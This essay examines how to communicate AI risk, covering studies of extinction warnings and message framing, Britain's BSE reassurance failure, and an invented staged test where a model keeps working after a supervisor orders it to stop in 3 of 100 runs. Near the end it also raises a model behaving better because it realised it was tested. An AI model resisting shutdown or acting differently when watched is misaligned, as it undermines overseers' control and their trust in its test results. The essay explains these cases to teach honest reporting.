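Critics of warnings about extinction often say they distract from harm AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of this argument in Scientific American in 2023 and asked for AI policy based on sound research instead of company papers full of hype. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. First, talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent. Second, these effects supposedly draw effort away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

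Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms, how serious those harms would be, or both.

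The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new people, the rating rose by 0.11, well within what chance could produce. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

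*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in treating this as proof that the claim of distraction is untrue. Participants could rate every harm highly, but a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Warnings about extinction probably don't make readers care less about biased algorithms, but nobody has shown whether they make governments do less about that bias.

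Another common criticism is that verbs like "think" and "decide" make AI sound human and feed hype. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. Both versions changed people's views in much the same way. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing could make AI safe. That part had no control group, so some people may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted.

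The loss of faith in testing matters to anyone who hopes to follow a warning with evidence. If the articles caused this loss, people who have just read that AI could destroy humanity may also be less likely to believe test results, including those that support the warning.

### Which messages move people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for talking about harms that people can picture in their own lives, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unconnected to their own experience. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

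Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. People had to choose between messages, so they couldn't rate everything highly, but this measures only relative preference, and even the best of the 18 messages may not persuade anyone to write to a politician. Each theme also had just three messages, so one badly written message could lower the average, as happened with mental health. In the group discussions, people cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

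The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a campaign agency, and they want to build demand for laws that reduce AI risk. Their advice fits the case of data centres, where a concrete local complaint led to restrictions within a year. Their advice on attention is now partly out of date, because Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction reached a huge audience in September 2026, although it did not make AI a priority for most Americans.

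Warnings about extinction can also persuade people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

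Among the 89 people who answered both times, out of about 180 in the room, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

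The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Even before the talk, the typical estimate was ten times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although only the Harvard question assumed unimpeded development. The event shows that an hour of argument can immediately change some people's views, but it can't show whether their new views were more accurate.

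Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, examined whether warnings help people use AI well. They showed 500 Americans sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. Some people saw only the usual small print, "AI can make mistakes". The rest first read cards describing particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Some cards were about health, and some people also learned why chatbots go wrong, for instance because they generate text by probability.

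The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the causes made no clear difference. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a gap that could be chance). People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading them, but those who knew least mainly lost trust. People became less keen to use a chatbot for medical questions, but still preferred one to a search engine for company when they were lonely.

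Zhou and colleagues did not check whether people's choices improved. Someone who now distrusts all of a chatbot's answers may be no better off than someone who trusted them all. The study cites a review of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) applies a similar idea to persuasive chatbots and reports that a warning before the conversation helps. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias had no detectable effect, so the wording or the topic probably matters.

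### Four strategies

The case for warning loudly rests on how bad the disaster could be. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Few people would wait for a 50% chance of a house fire before buying a smoke alarm. Hazards can also go unnoticed until somebody draws attention to them, as chemists did in 1974 with the threat to the ozone layer. This argument justifies warning often and prominently, even about something unlikely, but it doesn't justify exaggerating how likely the disaster is. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% can report that figure, which is frightening enough as it is.

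Other communicators prefer to stress concrete harms, such as biased loan models or unlicensed turbines, because people can check them and officials usually have some power to act on them now. But a law prompted by one harm may do nothing about another. Rules to protect children from chatbots, for example, won't stop an AI system from breaking out of a test environment. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks mainly about children may win the wrong law, and supporters could reasonably feel misled when they learn what the campaign was for.

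Correcting exaggeration protects people from bad policy and preserves communicators' credibility for when they need to raise an alarm. Masley's challenge to the water figure in *Empire of AI*, for example, led to a corrected line. But people who specialise in debunking fears rarely look as hard for dangers that the public has missed, and corrections go out of date. The finding that AI fakes were rare in the 2024 elections was accurate, but anyone who repeated it in November 2026 without giving the year would have misled people about that autumn's campaigns.

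The remaining approach is to ask people what they already believe and what they have to decide before choosing which facts to give them. In the early 1990s Ann Bostrom, Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan used this method to study radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Many people they interviewed thought that radon contaminated a house permanently, in which case there would be little point in testing for it. In fact radon decays within days, and ventilation fixes most houses. Starting with a cancer statistic would have frightened these homeowners without giving them any reason to act.

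This approach also accounts for the reasons for fear that death rates leave out, such as a passenger's lack of control in a robotaxi. But people can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. The women the online lender overcharged, for example, had no reason to raise the subject. Listening to people can improve a warning, but somebody still has to decide what to warn them about.

These strategies conflict less than their supporters suggest. A researcher can warn loudly about a concrete harm while giving accurate numbers and answering questions the public has asked. The choice is harder when an exaggeration or a soothing half-truth would work better than the truth.

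### "Beef is safe"

Britain's handling of mad cow disease shows how a reassuring half-truth can fail. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 the government banned the cattle parts most likely to carry it, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger on camera.

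On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught BSE from cattle. The human form, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk to people was remote and were anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry judged their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements about risk.

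The wording caused much of the damage. The BSE Inquiry explained that officials often failed to say that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. The public took their assurances to mean that people could not catch BSE. By then scientists had reasons to doubt this. They did not hide their growing knowledge of the disease, but nobody told the public that the official view of the risk had changed.

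The BSE Inquiry found that nobody explained the possible danger to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who believes a rule is only a formality has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. Reassurances that beef was safe may therefore have weakened the measures meant to make it safe. The same could happen with AI. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited abilities, so a company that says only "the risk is low" leaves out the condition its claim depends on. Staff who hear only that claim may become less careful as the models become more capable.

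According to The Independent, the inquiry recommended that expert committees should not water down their assessments for fear of alarming the public, and stated that "Uncertainty can justify action". But avoiding false reassurance did not require predicting mass deaths. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues estimated that variant CJD could eventually kill between about 60 and 136,000 people in Britain, and the final figure was close to the bottom of that range. A newspaper that printed only the top figure would have frightened people needlessly, while printing only the bottom figure would have been right by luck.

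### Can a useful mistake be left alone?

When a false belief leads people to behave sensibly, safety communicators can usually correct the belief and give a true reason for the behaviour. Suppose an office worker refuses to paste patients' records into a chatbot because she believes that the company's staff read every conversation. She is wrong, but her caution protects the patients. If a colleague tells her only that nobody reads most conversations, she may start pasting the records. A better reply would add that companies may store conversations and that hackers may steal them.

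Sometimes the true reason persuades fewer people. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this problem when they recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a child's suicide, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that such stories work partly because a vivid example makes a danger seem common. The stories are true, and parents have good reason to hear them. But a campaigner who counts on them to make people overestimate the danger is using a false belief, even without stating one.

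The best defence of exaggeration appeals to its consequences. If there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, a modest exaggeration that produces a good law seems a small wrong by comparison. In a 1989 interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists felt pressure to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. Critics have often quoted this as a confession, but they tend to leave out his next sentence, in which he hoped that this meant being both.

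The defence assumes that the communicator is right about the larger danger. If she is wrong, other people would find out through open argument, but they can't catch her mistake once she has decided which facts they may hear. British officials were sure that the public would over-react to BSE, and they were wrong about the risk itself. An exaggeration can also lead to the wrong law, and people who discover the exaggeration may dismiss true warnings as well.

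Safety communicators can't correct every mistaken belief, so they have to leave some alone. This seems acceptable if the communicator did nothing to cause the mistake, it harms nobody else, and correcting it would take time from something more important. But when a court, a legislature or a customer is about to act on the belief, the mistake will harm other people, and those who know better should speak. Communicators should never repeat the mistake or give an evasive answer to a direct question.

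In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok suggested asking whether one could defend a deception openly to the people it affects. The office worker's colleague could probably admit to having put off the conversation until after lunch, but campaigners could hardly tell supporters that they had knowingly used a wrong figure to get them to come.

### Published rules

In a 2020 *Nature* article, Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues offered five rules for communicating evidence. Experts should inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn readers in advance about misleading claims they are likely to meet. The first rule suits a government scientist better than a campaigner, whose job is to persuade. A campaigner can still follow the other four and be open about wanting a particular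 law.

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague verbal statements, such as saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

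Words can also hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. When an AI company rates a risk as "low", one reader may think of one in ten and another of one in a million, and that difference could decide whether they support a ban.

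### An invented example

In an invented example, a company tests whether its model stops work when a supervisor tells it to. The company runs the test in a simulated office and deliberately gives the model a task that it will fail if it stops. In 100 runs, the model obeys 97 times and carries on working three times.

A misleading headline would be:

> AI defies human orders and refuses to stop

Each part of that has some basis, since the model did carry on after an order to stop. But readers will picture a machine in real use that habitually disobeys real people. They can't tell that the test was staged or that the model usually obeyed.

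A misleading reassurance would be:

> Our model follows instructions, and no customer has ever been affected.

The first half is false in three runs out of 100. The second is true but irrelevant, because the test did not involve customers. Like "beef is safe", the statement encourages people to conclude that the problem can't happen.

An accurate statement takes more words:

> In 3 of 100 staged tests, our model kept working after a supervisor told it to stop. It obeyed in the other 97. The tests took place in a simulated office with no link to real systems, and we designed them to make stopping costly. In many more tests like these, we would expect it to disobey between 1% and 9% of the time. We do not know how often this would happen in ordinary use. It could be rarer, because few real tasks put the model under this pressure, or more common, because the model may have realised it was being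 tested and behaved better. An outside laboratory read the records of all 100 runs and agreed with our count, but did not repeat the tests. Until we understand the three failures, customers should require a person's approval before the model takes any action they cannot reverse.

The range comes from the sample size. If the true failure rate were about 0.6%, the lower end, three or more failures in 100 runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 8.5%, the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. By the rule of three, even a model with no failures in 100 runs could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

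Giving the range also helps prevent a later mistake. If the next version of the model fails five times in 100, up from three, a journalist could report that disobedience had risen by 67%. The arithmetic would be correct, but two identical models could easily differ by that much through luck. The company would need far more runs to show that the new version was worse.

Another tempting error is to apply the failure rate from a test designed to provoke failure to ordinary use. If customers told the model to stop a million times a day, a 3% rate would wrongly suggest 30,000 failures daily. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the company would have to count how often the model carries on after real instructions to stop, and publish both the failures and the total number of instructions.

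The sentence about the outside laboratory states what the checkers did and didn't do. Reading the records would reveal a miscount, but not a badly designed test. Repeating the tests would reveal a fluke, and designing new ones might reveal that the company had avoided the hardest cases. A phrase like "independently verified" could mean any of these checks. The last sentence tells customers what to do. The research on frightening messages suggests such advice is worth including, though nobody has tested this wording.

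Few people will read 150 words, so the headline has to be accurate on its own. "AI model ignored order to stop in 3 of 100 staged tests" is short enough for a newspaper, and someone who reads only the headline still learns how often this happened and that the tests were staged.

Communicators can order the facts to suit the audience. People who assume that AI always does as it is told should hear about the three failures first. People who believe that AI systems routinely defy their owners should first hear that the test was staged and that the model obeyed 97 times. Both groups should hear all of these facts, because people pass statements on, and the next reader may hold the opposite mistaken belief.
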